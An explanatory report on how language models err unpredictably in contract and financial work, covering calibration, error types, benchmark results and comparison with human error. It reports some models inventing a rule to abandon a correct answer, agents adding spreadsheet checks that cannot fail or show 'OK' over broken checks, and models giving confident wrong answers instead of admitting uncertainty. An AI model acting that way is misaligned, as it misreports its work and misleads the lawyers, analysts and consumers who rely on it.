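# Detecting and handling unpredictable errors of language models in high-stakes work

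## What an unpredictable error is

An unpredictable error of a language model is a wrong output that the user could not have foreseen from the task or noticed from the answer's appearance. Language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Lawyers use them to find clauses in contracts, and analysts use them to extract figures from company reports. Much of their output is correct, and a wrong value usually looks like the correct ones around it.

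A contract test from early 2025 gives an example. In the Vals Legal AI Report, three of four legal AI tools questioned about contracts had missed a most-favoured-nation clause, a promise to give one customer terms at least as good as any other customer gets. A human lawyer found it. Waisberg (2025), in *‘Missed-MFN-Gate’ and AI Contract Review*, then pasted the terms of the same contract into GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time. GPT-4o replied that the contract had no such clause, and correctly explained that these clauses usually promise terms no less favourable than others receive. The contract promised the client access to the supplier's staff "no less favorable than what it provides any other customer". Later that day, the same prompts produced a reply that quoted this sentence but still concluded that the contract had no explicit most-favoured-nation clause. A lawyer who asked only once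 would have received a clear, well-informed but wrong answer and had no reason to ask again. The test covers only one clause and one superseded model, so it gives no error rate, and Waisberg runs a company that sells a competing tool.

The difference between the two replies comes from how a language model produces text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Most products pick partly at random, so two runs of the same question can diverge at any point. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, but runs can still differ. Horace He and collaborators traced the main cause to server load in a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines (quoted in Willison, 2025). The provider processes many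 users' requests together in batches of varying size, and the batch size affects how the arithmetic is rounded. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and all the text after that token may then differ.

This procedure doesn't make false sentences any clumsier than true ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training makes the problem worse. They say models guess because both training and the usual tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

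This may not matter much in a casual question. Work is high-stakes when an error in it is damaging, hard to reverse, or likely to be discovered late. A missed contract clause in a company acquisition can be all three, because the buyer takes over the contract along with the company. Mondaq's *The Hidden Risks Of AI-Generated Due Diligence* says a mid-sized acquisition can involve up to 1,500 documents, and warns that an overlooked provision may have consequences only after the deal has closed.

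### Errors and hallucinations

An error is an output that departs from what the task required, so the definition is incomplete until someone writes down what the task required. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) requires any claim about reliability to have a definition of failure, stated operating conditions, and evidence.

*A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) paired insurance contracts with scenarios and had models label each pair as covered, denied or not applicable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the answer key on 509 of 580 pairs, or 88%. The most common mismatch across the models was "denied" where the key had "not applicable", which means that no clause in the contract governed the event. The difference may not matter to a policyholder deciding whether to claim, but it does matter to an insurer that has to name the exclusion it relies on.

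Hallucination is a narrower idea that covers only invented or unsupported content presented as fact, such as a clause that isn't in the contract. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), FINRA, which regulates brokers in the United States, uses the word for any inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as factual. That definition covers almost every error. The narrower meaning is more useful because a checker can often expose an invention by looking for the source. Fabricated court cases are the best-known kind of hallucination, and a running count in the Law Gazette (2026) had reached 1,598 cases of hallucinated content by June 2026. Howorth, quoted in the same article, sees a harder problem in "a real, plausible clause that is simply wrong" for the matter at hand.

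Many errors in financial work involve no invented figures, so a reader who searches the source document for the wrong number will find it. *FinanceComplexQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on questions about long financial documents. Some answers used the right table but the wrong row, or gave a figure for the whole group when the question was about one segment.

Other errors are omissions. On one set of planning tasks in the same benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 84 out of 100 for faithfulness (whether the documents supported its claims) but only 33 for coverage of the required points. Mint's *Trusting AI with your money is subject to market risks* (2026) describes another example, from a British test of money questions. A model advised paying off the debts with the highest interest first, which is common advice, but did not mention that unpaid rent or council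 tax can have far worse consequences than a credit card balance.

### Four senses of "unpredictable"

People who call a model's errors unpredictable may mean that they cannot tell which cases will fail, whether a failed case will fail again, whether the answer will show any sign of failure, or how bad the failure will be. These are separate problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

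A user can often learn which kinds of question are hard for a model without knowing which cases will fail. In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had six models extract 26 fields from 24 contracts and scored them by F1, which penalises both missed and spurious answers and reaches 1 when there are none. The top-scoring model reached 0.99 on the names of the parties but 0.46 on how often payments fall due, and most of the other models were also weak on payment frequency. (The researchers work for the company that makes the top-scoring model, and their scoring compared text without converting dates or currencies to a common format, so some of the "errors" may be differences of format.) A user who knows these results has reason to distrust the payment frequency column but still can't tell which of the 24 contracts have wrong entries.

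Obvious clues may not help predict where a model will err. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) hid one clause in each of 119 recent commercial contracts and had six models choose the missing text from several options. They chose correctly 87% of the time, and all six were right on 87 of the contracts. Fifteen contracts accounted for about three quarters of the errors, but accuracy had no relation to the length of the contract, the length of the clause or the position of the gap. Reviewers would therefore have gained nothing by choosing the longer contracts for closer reading.

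An error can be unpredictable whether or not it recurs when the model repeats the task. Suppose a model reads a table headed "in thousands" as if the figures were in single dollars, and does so on every run. Once someone has found the error, they can predict that a rerun will repeat it. Before that, nothing in the task or the answer pointed to the error, and asking five times would have produced the same wrong figure five times. In the case of the most-favoured-nation clause, the error did not recur, and a second attempt, made for no particular reason, found the text that the first had missed.

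A sign of failure is anything that sends the reader back to the source, such as a hedge, a gap or a low confidence score. In the British test, which looked for such signs, an experienced assistant to financial advisers asked 18 models 121 money questions, five times each. The assistant marked an answer wrong if it left out any figure, deadline, rule or warning that an adviser would consider essential. By that strict standard, the 17 current models were right 43% of the time, and they rarely flagged uncertainty. A firm that sells tools to financial advisers commissioned the study, so the 43% calls for some caution.

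Errors also differ in severity. When Air Canada's chatbot described a refund policy for bereaved travellers that did not exist, a tribunal ordered the airline to pay the customer 812 Canadian dollars. One of the wrong answers about pensions in the British test could have exposed the saver to a tax charge of up to £17,500. Both answers misstated a rule, but the wording of such an error is a poor guide to the harm it will do, which depends on what the user does next. In a contract, the harm also depends heavily on which field is wrong. A wrong title is a nuisance, while a wrong notice period can lock a company in for another year.

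Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide the reliability of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) into consistency between runs, robustness to changes in wording or conditions, predictability and safety. They borrow from aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated such questions separately. They use "predictability" to mean only whether an agent's confidence shows when it is likely to fail. The severity of failures comes under safety. They point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working alone.

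### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

That 90% is an accuracy, the share of answers that are right. It doesn't show which answers are wrong. For that, the user needs a score for each answer, such as the model's own statement of how sure it is. Such a score can be good in two quite different ways.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. To measure it, researchers group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if the answers it marks "80% sure" are right 80% of the time and the other groups match too.

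Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't identify which answers are wrong. In 100 answers, 90 are right and 10 are wrong, which makes 900 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Both answers in each pair have the same confidence, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

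Another model with the same accuracy might mark each of its 90 right answers "95% sure" and each of its 10 wrong ones "85% sure". It is badly calibrated, since the answers marked 85% are never right. But its AUROC is 1, and a user who reads only the ten answers marked 85% finds every mistake. The user can also easily repair the calibration by checking a sample, then relabelling 85% as "wrong" and 95% as "right". Relabelling doesn't help the model that gives every answer the same score.

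Real models fall between these two. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, reports that Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.845 on fields it extracted from 800 receipts. That is well above guessing, but if a correct answer were paired with a wrong one at random, the wrong one would still have the higher confidence roughly one time in six. Calibration can also improve without discrimination improving. Rabanser and colleagues had agents built on 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, rate their own confidence after each task. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination generally improved on simulated customer service but not on a set of general research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

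### What 98.5% accuracy means for 2,000 contracts

A small error rate still produces many errors when a model processes a large number of items. Say a company has a model extract 12 fields from each of 2,000 contracts, and the model gets 98.5% of the values right. Then 360 of the 24,000 values are wrong.

The number of contracts affected by those 360 errors depends on how the errors are distributed. If each error is independent of the others, the chance that all 12 fields of a contract are right is 0.985 to the power of 12, or about 83%. Around 1,670 contracts are then wholly right and around 330 contain an error, nearly always just one. The work is 98.5% accurate by field but 83% accurate by contract, so it helps to ask which figure a supplier is quoting.

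Errors seldom fall so evenly, since a bad scan or an odd piece of drafting can spoil several fields at once. Gurram measured this clustering on receipts and forms as a "design effect" of between 1.84 and 2.45. At a value of 2, checking 10,000 fields gives only about as much information on the error rate as checking 5,000 independent ones would. If the 2,000 contracts had a design effect of 2, the 360 errors would sit in about 230 contracts instead of 330. (The calculation assumes that each contract has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution. Gurram's documents were also much harder for the model than these imaginary contracts, so 230 is an illustration and not a forecast.)

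At the extreme, 30 contracts have all 12 fields wrong and the other 1,970 are perfect. Fewer contracts then need repair, but they are easier to miss. A random spot check of 50 contracts would include none of the bad 30 nearly half the time, and the company would conclude that the contracts were all correct. With independent errors, the same check would almost certainly include at least one contract with an error.

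A confidence score changes these odds only if it tends to differ between wrong and correct values. Suppose the company can afford to have someone reread a tenth of the values, 2,400 of them, and chooses them using a score whose AUROC is 0.5. On average, the reader will come across 36 of the 360 errors, the same as with a random selection, and the other 324 will stay in the file.

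## Where models go wrong in financial and contract work

Someone who can reread only a tenth of a model's output will find more errors if they know what kinds to look for. Models tend to go wrong with figures and contracts in a limited number of ways, and a check that catches one kind of error may miss another. For example, redoing a division will catch an arithmetic error but not a figure taken from the wrong year.

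### Errors in financial figures

Suppose a company's revenue falls from $480 million in 2024 to $444 million in 2025, and an analyst asks a model for the percentage change. The percentage change is the difference divided by the starting value, (444 − 480) / 480 = −7.5%. The table shows how six errors would affect the answer.

| Error | What the model does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong row | Uses the revenue of the largest segment, which fell from $310m to $295m | −4.8% |
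| Wrong year | Starts from the 2023 revenue of $465m | −4.5% |
| Wrong sign | Subtracts in the wrong order | +7.5% |
| Wrong scale | Reads a table in thousands of dollars as if it were in single dollars | A fall of $36,000, though still −7.5% |
| Wrong operation | Divides by 444 instead of 480 | −8.1% |
| Invented figure | Can't find the 2024 revenue and supplies $452m | −1.8% |

All of the percentages are believable. Companies often grow by 7.5% in a year, so a reader who redoes the division and gets 7.5 may not notice that the minus sign is missing. The −8.1% has the right sign, is close to the correct value, and comes from the correct revenue figures. Revenue would have to rise by 8.1% from its 2025 level to get back to $480 million. The scale error doesn't change the percentage because the factor of a thousand cancels out, so a correct growth rate doesn't show that the dollar amounts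 next to it are right.

Models seem to make far more errors in selecting data than in arithmetic. *FinDeepIndicator* (2026) tested research agents on constructing financial indicators from start to finish. The researchers recorded the first error in each of 300 failed cases, 100 from each of three set-ups. In 87.7% of cases, that error was in the data: the agent had extracted the wrong value (50.1%), lacked a necessary figure (19.8%), used the wrong time window (10.2%) or mishandled a unit conversion (7.6%). The first error was a wrong formula in 8.6% of cases and an arithmetic or rounding error in only 2.6%. Recording only the first error may undercount errors in later steps, because an agent that starts with the wrong figure can also go on to use the wrong formula.

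A good database makes the right figure easier to find, but periods can still cause confusion. Kim and Huang (2026), in *FinRetrieval*, asked agents for 500 specific figures from company reports. Claude Opus 4.5 got 90.8% right when it could query a structured database and 19.8% with web search alone, where it often gave up without answering. Of its 46 failures with the database, 63% involved the wrong period and 20% the wrong data series, and one was a sign error. Part of the trouble is that companies name their financial years differently. A year that ends in March 2025 is "fiscal 2024" at some companies and "fiscal 2025" at others. (Kim and Huang work for Daloopa, which sells the database.)

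Some kinds of error are also harder for a model to recognise than others. In *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) sorted financial errors into six kinds: a wrong time, a wrong number, a wrong entity (such as a company or product), a wrong relation ("decreased" for "increased"), a statement that contradicts the source, and a statement that cannot be verified from the source. They planted these errors in answers to questions about financial reports and asked models to mark and correct them. OpenAI's o3, a strong model at the time, had an F1 score of 84 out of 100 on wrong times but only 52 on wrong numbers and 29 on contradictions. Errors had to be labelled correctly to count, so o3 may have found some of the contradictions but mislabelled them. It scored 90 on the simpler task of judging whether an answer contained any error.

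The "wrong number" label in FRED covers misread values, bad rounding, wrong units and misapplied formulas. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark on American company filings, has separate labels for errors in units, precision and formulas. Separate labels are more useful to a checker, who finds a unit error by reading the table's heading and a formula error by redoing the calculation.

Models can also report a correct figure for the wrong quantity. In *MBABench-2.0*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build financial spreadsheets from scratch. In one task, agents had to give the cash-flow movement in a company's share capital, which was 26.4 million, but seven gave the balance, 933.6 million. In another task, agents' spreadsheets showed staff receiving their full monthly salary twice a month.

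The agents often added checks to their spreadsheets, but many of these checks could not expose such errors. In one workbook, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra forecast each item as its average over the past five years, then tested whether the forecast lay between the lowest and highest values from those years. This test could not fail, because an average always lies within that range. Poeltl and colleagues also found dozens of workbooks in which the summary cell could show "OK" while some of the checks it summarized were broken.

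### Errors in contracts

An answer about a contract can quote a clause accurately and still be wrong, because another clause changes its effect. Suppose clause 9 of a supply contract limits the supplier's liability to £500,000. Clause 14, several pages later, excludes breaches of confidentiality from that limit. The supplier leaks the customer's data, and the customer's lawyer asks a model how much the customer can claim. The model's answer is "up to £500,000, under clause 9". A lawyer who checks the citation finds the limit in clause 9 and may have no reason to read on to clause 14.

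A model could make several other errors with the same contract:

- **Wrong cross-reference.** It reports that the exception covers breaches of clause 11, on delivery, when the exception refers to clause 12, on confidentiality.
- **Missed contradiction.** A schedule at the back sets the limit at twice the annual fee, and the model reports the £500,000 without mentioning the conflict.
- **Invented term.** It adds that the limit excludes fraud, as many such limits do, although this contract has no such wording.
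- **Missed tilt against the client.** It calls the clause standard and doesn't point out that the customer's own liability has no limit.

The lawyer can find the invented term by searching the contract, and the wrong cross-reference by looking up clause 11. The missed exception, contradiction and tilt are omissions, so the answer contains no false wording to look up, and the lawyer has to read the rest of the contract to find them.

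A model can find the right clause and still apply it incorrectly. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) analysed one widely accessible model's wrong answers to questions about credit cards. In 70% of them, the model had identified the right concept but applied the wrong formula or contractual rule, often after retrieving the right wording from the agreement. In some answers, it treated a fixed fee as a balance that earns interest, and in others it applied a penalty rate although nothing had triggered it.

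Stronger models have trouble with rules too. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) is about rules whose exceptions have their own exceptions. One of its tests used 949 cases from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, several of which are about contracts. A rule engine, which applies explicit conditions in a fixed order, was significantly more accurate overall than Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The cases also covered topics such as hearsay and the jurisdiction of courts, so the result doesn't measure how often models miss an exception in a contract.

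Models also leave exceptions out of the clauses they write. Narayanan and Singh's *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (September 2026) tested four small, cheap models on 22 types of clause. Each prompt targeted one of 34 ways a clause can fail, such as an incomplete exception or an unsuitable jurisdiction. Each of the 8,869 resulting clauses received marks on nine aspects of quality, and its worst mark decided its overall grade. Averaging the marks would have hidden serious defects, because the models were generally good at structure and formal drafting.

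By that standard, 23.9% of the clauses were ready to use, and 22.9% were at the fourth of five risk levels, "problematic or potentially unenforceable". Only seven clauses were at the fifth. GPT-5.4 Nano did best of the four models, but one of its clauses limited the provider's liability to the fees paid, without exceptions for confidentiality, fraud or infringement of intellectual property. A careful reader could have found the exception in clause 14 of the supply contract above, but these exceptions were missing from the text.

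The 22.9% is probably higher than the rate in ordinary drafting, because the prompts targeted known weaknesses. Three language models did the grading, including one of the four being tested, and people reviewed only about a tenth of the clauses.

Models may find it even harder to notice when a clause is unfavourable to the client. In *XLaw-JP-27B*, Shin (2026) built a contract review test from Japanese government model contracts and their official commentary. The language model acts for a start-up, receives a clause from the other side and has to list the risks. Each answer is compared with three to six points from the commentary. On 93 clauses, Claude Opus 5.5 covered 47.5% of the points. Shin's own, much smaller model covered 24% and was weakest on clauses unfavourable to the client. Its review of a trademark licence raised general concerns such as missing royalties and an unclear term,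 but missed that misuse by the licensee could allow anyone to demand cancellation of the trademark, which was the reason for the clause.

### What planted errors can't show

Researchers often plant errors in documents so that they know exactly where each one is. For *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to insert flaws into real contracts, producing more than 7,500 altered versions. The five kinds of flaw were ambiguity, omission, misused terminology, broken structure and inconsistency. Each kind could conflict with either another part of the contract or the law, giving ten categories.

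Four models had to say whether a contract contained a flaw. On one of the two sets of contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged over 90% of the contracts with a planted flaw, but only about 49% of the contracts it flagged had one. Its accuracy was about 48%, slightly worse than tossing a coin. These figures imply that it also flagged around 95% of the unaltered contracts, so its flags were almost useless for distinguishing flawed contracts from unaltered ones.

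When the models had to explain the flaws, their explanations scored around 4 out of 5 for clarity and mostly around 2 for completeness. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may do much better. (The clause-generation study also uses the name CLAUSE for part of its method, but the two are unrelated.)

Neither CLAUSE nor FRED can show how often errors occur in practice, because the researchers chose which errors to plant. Wrong times make up 31% of the planted errors in FRED's larger training set, but that reflects how the set was made, not how often models make that error. Roy Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that the flaws in CLAUSE are also separate from one another, whereas in a real contract an ambiguous definition may cause an inconsistency ten pages later. The unaltered contracts may also have flaws of their own, and if a model flags a genuine ambiguity that the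 original lawyers left in, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm.

A model may also learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. Tan and colleagues trained Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, on 36,000 examples made in the same way as their test. Phi-4 scored 94 overall, against 72 for o3, which had no such training. Phi-4 may have become good at finding financial errors, or it may have learned to recognise the kinds of errors this method tends to produce.

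In a more direct test, Shin planted one-sided terms, such as unlimited liability for one party, in 322 sound clauses and trained a model on reviews of the altered clauses. The model's score on the points from the official commentary rose only from 0.240 to 0.242. The commentary focuses on consequences specific to start-ups, such as how a clause affects a later sale of the company, and training on the planted problems had not taught the model to look for those. Shin tested only one small model on one set of contracts, but the result is a reason not to assume that a tool that scores well on planted flaws will find the problems that matter to a particular client.

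### How accurate current models are

Models' scores on financial work depend heavily on the task. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) tests models on the work of an entry-level financial analyst, using company filings and search tools. An answer gets no credit if it is wrong on any fact or number that the graders consider essential. At the end of October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.4%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 58.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 53.5%. Even the strongest model passed every check on only a little over half of the questions. The best score in each category ranged from 84.8% for analysing a company's earnings to 34.5% for building a financial model.

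The spreadsheet tasks in MBABench-2.0 gave similar results. The top agent got all the numbers right on 59% of the tasks rated medium or harder, and on 45% of the hardest group. When Poeltl and colleagues also required workbooks to meet professional standards, such as formulas a reviewer can follow, the best pass rate over all 101 tasks was 16%. They estimate the longest task would take an experienced modeller 33 hours. However, they give no human baseline, so it is unclear how many of these workbooks an analyst would have got right.

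According to AllMind AI's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a vendor's second-hand account, the average forecast error was about 17.1% in professional analysts' reports and between 17.5% and 27.6% in AI agents' reports.

Long loan contracts combine financial and contract work. Vals AI's *CorpFin* (2026) tests models on questions about credit agreements. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 73.2%, and the next two models were within two points. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have levelled off. A plateau so far below 100% could come from very hard questions or from flaws in the answer key, and the scores alone don't show which.

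The clearest human comparison in law is the multiple-choice section of the 2026 Japanese bar exam, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 171 out of 175, as Shin reports. Human candidates averaged 118.1, and those who passed averaged 126.2. The same model met 97.8% of the requirements when it drafted whole contracts from a list of agreed terms that included everything the contract had to contain. It covered less than half of the expert points when it reviewed clauses, a task in which it had to work out for itself what was missing or dangerous.

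No lawyers took the review test, and a good lawyer might also miss many of the commentary's points or raise valid points it doesn't mention. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the answers, including its own.

An exam of this kind doesn't test legal research, which requires a model to find and cite the right authority. The older models in CLAUSE identified the law that a planted flaw violated less than 14% of the time. Shin's small model answered one exam question correctly but supported part of its reasoning with a case number that Shin could not verify. A lawyer who checked only the conclusion would have missed this, and false citations have ended up in court filings.

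### Answers to consumers' money questions

Members of the public usually ask about money without supplying a document, so the model relies on its training or on whatever a web search returns. In 2026 Which?, a British consumer organisation, put 15 common questions about pensions, tax, savings and similar matters to the free versions of five AI tools. Its experts marked each answer out of 20 for accuracy. The average mark ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. These figures don't show what share of the answers were right.

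ChatGPT invented a savings product. Many of the other wrong answers had once been correct, or were correct in another country. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024, and ChatGPT recommended a pensions advice service that had closed. When a question about travel insurance didn't mention the United Kingdom, ChatGPT and Gemini answered that insurers look back 60 to 180 days for existing medical conditions. British insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years, so a traveller who relied on that answer might fail to declare an illness. Checking that a source exists won't expose errors like these, so the reader also has to check its date and the country it applies to.

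A model may also answer a question without correcting a mistake in it. In 2025, Which? gave six tools 40 questions on money, law, health and consumer rights for *Can you trust AI*. One question asked how to invest "my £25k annual ISA allowance", although the limit for these tax-free accounts was £20,000. According to the Which? press release, neither ChatGPT nor Copilot corrected the figure. Someone who followed their advice could have broken the tax rules.

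Google objected that 15 questions are too few to be representative, and OpenAI said its own tests with web search gave different results. Both points are fair, and paying users may get better models. The larger British test described earlier also found many incomplete or wrong answers, though by a stricter standard.

### Which errors have become rare

Simple arithmetic is now a minor cause of failure. *SAHM* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic financial questions, found that models rarely failed at the arithmetic in accounting problems but often chose the wrong calculation. In 15% of its accounting errors, GPT-5 reached the right answer, then invented a rule to justify switching to a wrong one.

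Looking up a plainly stated figure has also become fairly reliable. In Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (May 2026), models did best on the simple retrieval categories. The next version replaced those categories with harder ones and marked answers more strictly, and Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 64.4% to 51.5%. Agents still make retrieval errors when they have to choose between similar tables and periods, as the failures in FinDeepIndicator show.

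The share of failures caused by one kind of error depends partly on how common other errors are, so a small share alone doesn't show that the error has become rare. Comparing strong and weak models helps show whether it has. Poeltl and colleagues looked for the cause of every spreadsheet with wrong numbers. Among eight agents built on Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen models, 47% of the failures came from building or delivering the spreadsheet, for example by entering a payment as income or leaving the answer cells blank. Among the 12 Claude and GPT agents, which failed on fewer tasks, the share was 13%.

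The Claude and GPT agents made far fewer mistakes of that sort, but they misread instructions and lacked professional judgment about as often as the weaker agents. These two causes accounted for 85% of their failures. Some agents, for instance, repaid debt only from cash and left unused a credit line the bank had already committed. Others compared a gross profit that included other operating income with a budget figure that excluded it. An experienced analyst would have avoided both mistakes without being told, so a reviewer who checks the spreadsheet only against the written instructions could easily miss them.

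## How model errors differ from human errors

A senior lawyer who reviews a junior colleague's work usually has some idea of where to look for errors, such as in unusual clauses, pages finished late at night, and points on which the junior sounded unsure. These habits will work on a model's output only if the model makes errors similar to those people make, and in similar places.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

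The psychologist James Reason classified human errors by comparing what a person intended with what happened. Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* includes medical examples. A physician who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip, an action that did not go as planned. A nurse who forgets a dose and gives it late has had a lapse, a failure of memory. A physician who adjusts a dose with the wrong formula has made a mistake, an action that went as planned but followed a wrong plan.

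Mistakes can be rule-based or knowledge-based. In a rule-based mistake, someone misapplies a good rule, applies a bad one, or fails to apply one that fits. In a knowledge-based mistake, the person knows no suitable rule. For example, a junior doctor might not know that patients with kidney disease need a different dose.

In contract work, a slip might be typing "30 days" where the contract has "90 days", which anyone who compares the two will see. The same comparison would not reveal a rule-based mistake, such as reporting a liability limit without its exception. In a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, Reason considered mistakes much harder to detect than slips and lapses, partly because people may disagree about what the right plan would have been.

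Model errors can look like any of Reason's categories of human error. A figure from the wrong row looks like a slip, and a missed exception looks like a rule-based mistake. But the categories are hard to apply to models because they depend on what the person intended, and a reader can't tell from a wrong figure whether the model misread the table or misinterpreted the question.

Reason also traced nearly all human errors to one pattern, in which the mind falls back on a response that is frequent and familiar in that setting when attention, memory or knowledge runs short. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route normally driven with a single-decker, and a low bridge sheared off the top deck, killing six people. A model makes a similar kind of error when it reports a fraud exclusion that many contracts have but this one lacks.

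### The argument that model errors are different

*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes four features of human error. People tend to err at the edges of their knowledge. Their errors cluster, so someone who makes one calculus error is likely to make others. They err more when tired or distracted. They also often admit ignorance, so someone who is bad at calculus will probably answer some calculus questions with "I don't know".

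Many familiar checks rely on these features. Casinos, for example, rotate their dealers because people make more errors when they do the same task for too long. Schneier and Sanders argue that model errors have none of the four features. The errors come at seemingly random times, are spread evenly across subjects, and sound as confident as correct answers. Schneier and Sanders conclude that people need new kinds of checks for model errors.

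They think some old checks still help. Having a model double-check its work is useful to some extent, although the model may also invent a plausible explanation for its error. They also suggest asking the model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers, a process that would exhaust a human colleague. Their essay gives examples but no measurements. Other researchers have since collected data relevant to each premise.

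### Hard questions and easy ones

The first premise is only partly true of people. People make knowledge-based mistakes at the edge of what they know, but Reason found that slips are most likely during well-practised tasks in familiar surroundings. A lawyer who has read a thousand notice clauses may misread the next one because the work has become automatic.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and editing tasks such as reformatting a list. Each question had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, based on how often people expected an average person to fail it.

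The models were less accurate on questions that are harder for humans, so their errors were not random. But they also failed on some very easy questions. Only GPT-4 came close to avoiding this, with almost perfect results on science questions up to medium difficulty. It improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. A user could therefore expect more errors on hard questions but could not assume that the answers to easy ones were correct.

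All of those models are now several generations old, and none reasoned at length before answering. For a newer comparison, *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote 200 puzzles, each with three clues to different senses of one Dutch word. For example, *advocaat* is the answer to clues about a football coach, a drink and a lawyer. Three native speakers attempted each puzzle, and 54% of their answers were right. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, got 88.8% right. The table groups the puzzles by how many of the three people solved them. The last column follows from the other figures.

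| People who solved it | Puzzles | GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy | Share of its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 72.5% | 53% |
| One | 47 | 90.4% | 20% |
| Two | 53 | 93.4% | 16% |
| All three | 57 | 95.3% | 12% |

Someone who checked only the 43 puzzles that none of the three people solved would read about a fifth of the model's answers and find about half of its errors. That is much better than checking at random, but it would miss the other half, including the errors on puzzles that all three people solved.

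Quiz questions show a similar but messier pattern. Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, took nearly 4,000 Japanese questions from a quiz app that records how many players get each one right. In general, models made more errors on questions that more people got wrong. In half of the set-ups, however, the model's error rate was highest on fairly easy questions, which between 20% and 40% of players got wrong. One question asked for a portable light whose name comes from the Ancient Greek word for "torch". The answer is "lantern", and 67% of players knew it, but GPT-4o often answered "torch". (Players could buzz in before the end of a question, so their success rates partly reflect haste.)

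### Clusters, fatigue and admitted ignorance

In the quiz data, models made more errors on some subjects than on others. GPT-4o was wrong on 3.4% of questions whose answer had its own Wikipedia article and on 12.7% of those whose answer had no Wikipedia entry at all. For human players, the difference was about one percentage point. Models also did worse than usual when the answer was a number. Sugiura and colleagues suggest that such questions often require several facts at once, as in counting how many American states have a coastline.

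Model errors on contracts cluster too. In the hidden-clause test, a few contracts accounted for most of the errors. A reviewer can use such clusters but may have to test the model to find them. For example, few people would guess that a model's accuracy depends on whether the answer has a Wikipedia article, since this has almost no effect on people's accuracy.

Reason lists fatigue, fear, heat and noise as conditions that make human error more likely, though none of them is necessary or sufficient. A model doesn't get tired, so contracts it reviews late at night don't need more checking than the rest. Its performance can still vary from run to run. In *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a test of twelve models on medical assessment tasks, several models that were flawless on one run failed outright on another.

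Model errors depend on some working conditions, especially how much reasoning a model does before it answers. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the Dutch puzzles fell from 88.8% to 69.9%. Users can often choose and record the amount of reasoning, unlike a colleague's tiredness. Document length may also matter. Schneier and Sanders note that some models recall the beginning and end of a long text better than the middle, much as people do, although training has reduced the problem.

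The fourth premise, that people admit ignorance and models don't, has more support. One person who attempted all 200 Dutch puzzles missed 78, leaving 47 of those blank and giving a wrong word for 31. GPT-5.6 Sol missed 25 in the run that van Noord and Voors examined. It gave a wrong word for 18 and ran out of tokens before answering the other seven. The model gave fewer wrong words than the person, but they made up 72% of its misses, compared with 40% of the person's. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, since its instructions asked for a single word.

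Zhou and colleagues found that this problem had grown as developers trained models to follow instructions. Early models often produced something that wasn't an answer, which a user would notice. Later ones gave plausible wrong answers instead. By GPT-4, non-answers had almost disappeared. Across the models in general, non-answers did not reliably become more common as questions got harder.

People can only admit to ignorance they are aware of. Reason observes that people fail to notice many of their own errors, and the physician who wrote 5 milligrams would presumably have sounded as sure as usual. The premise therefore fits knowledge-based mistakes much better than slips.

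### Errors that people and models share

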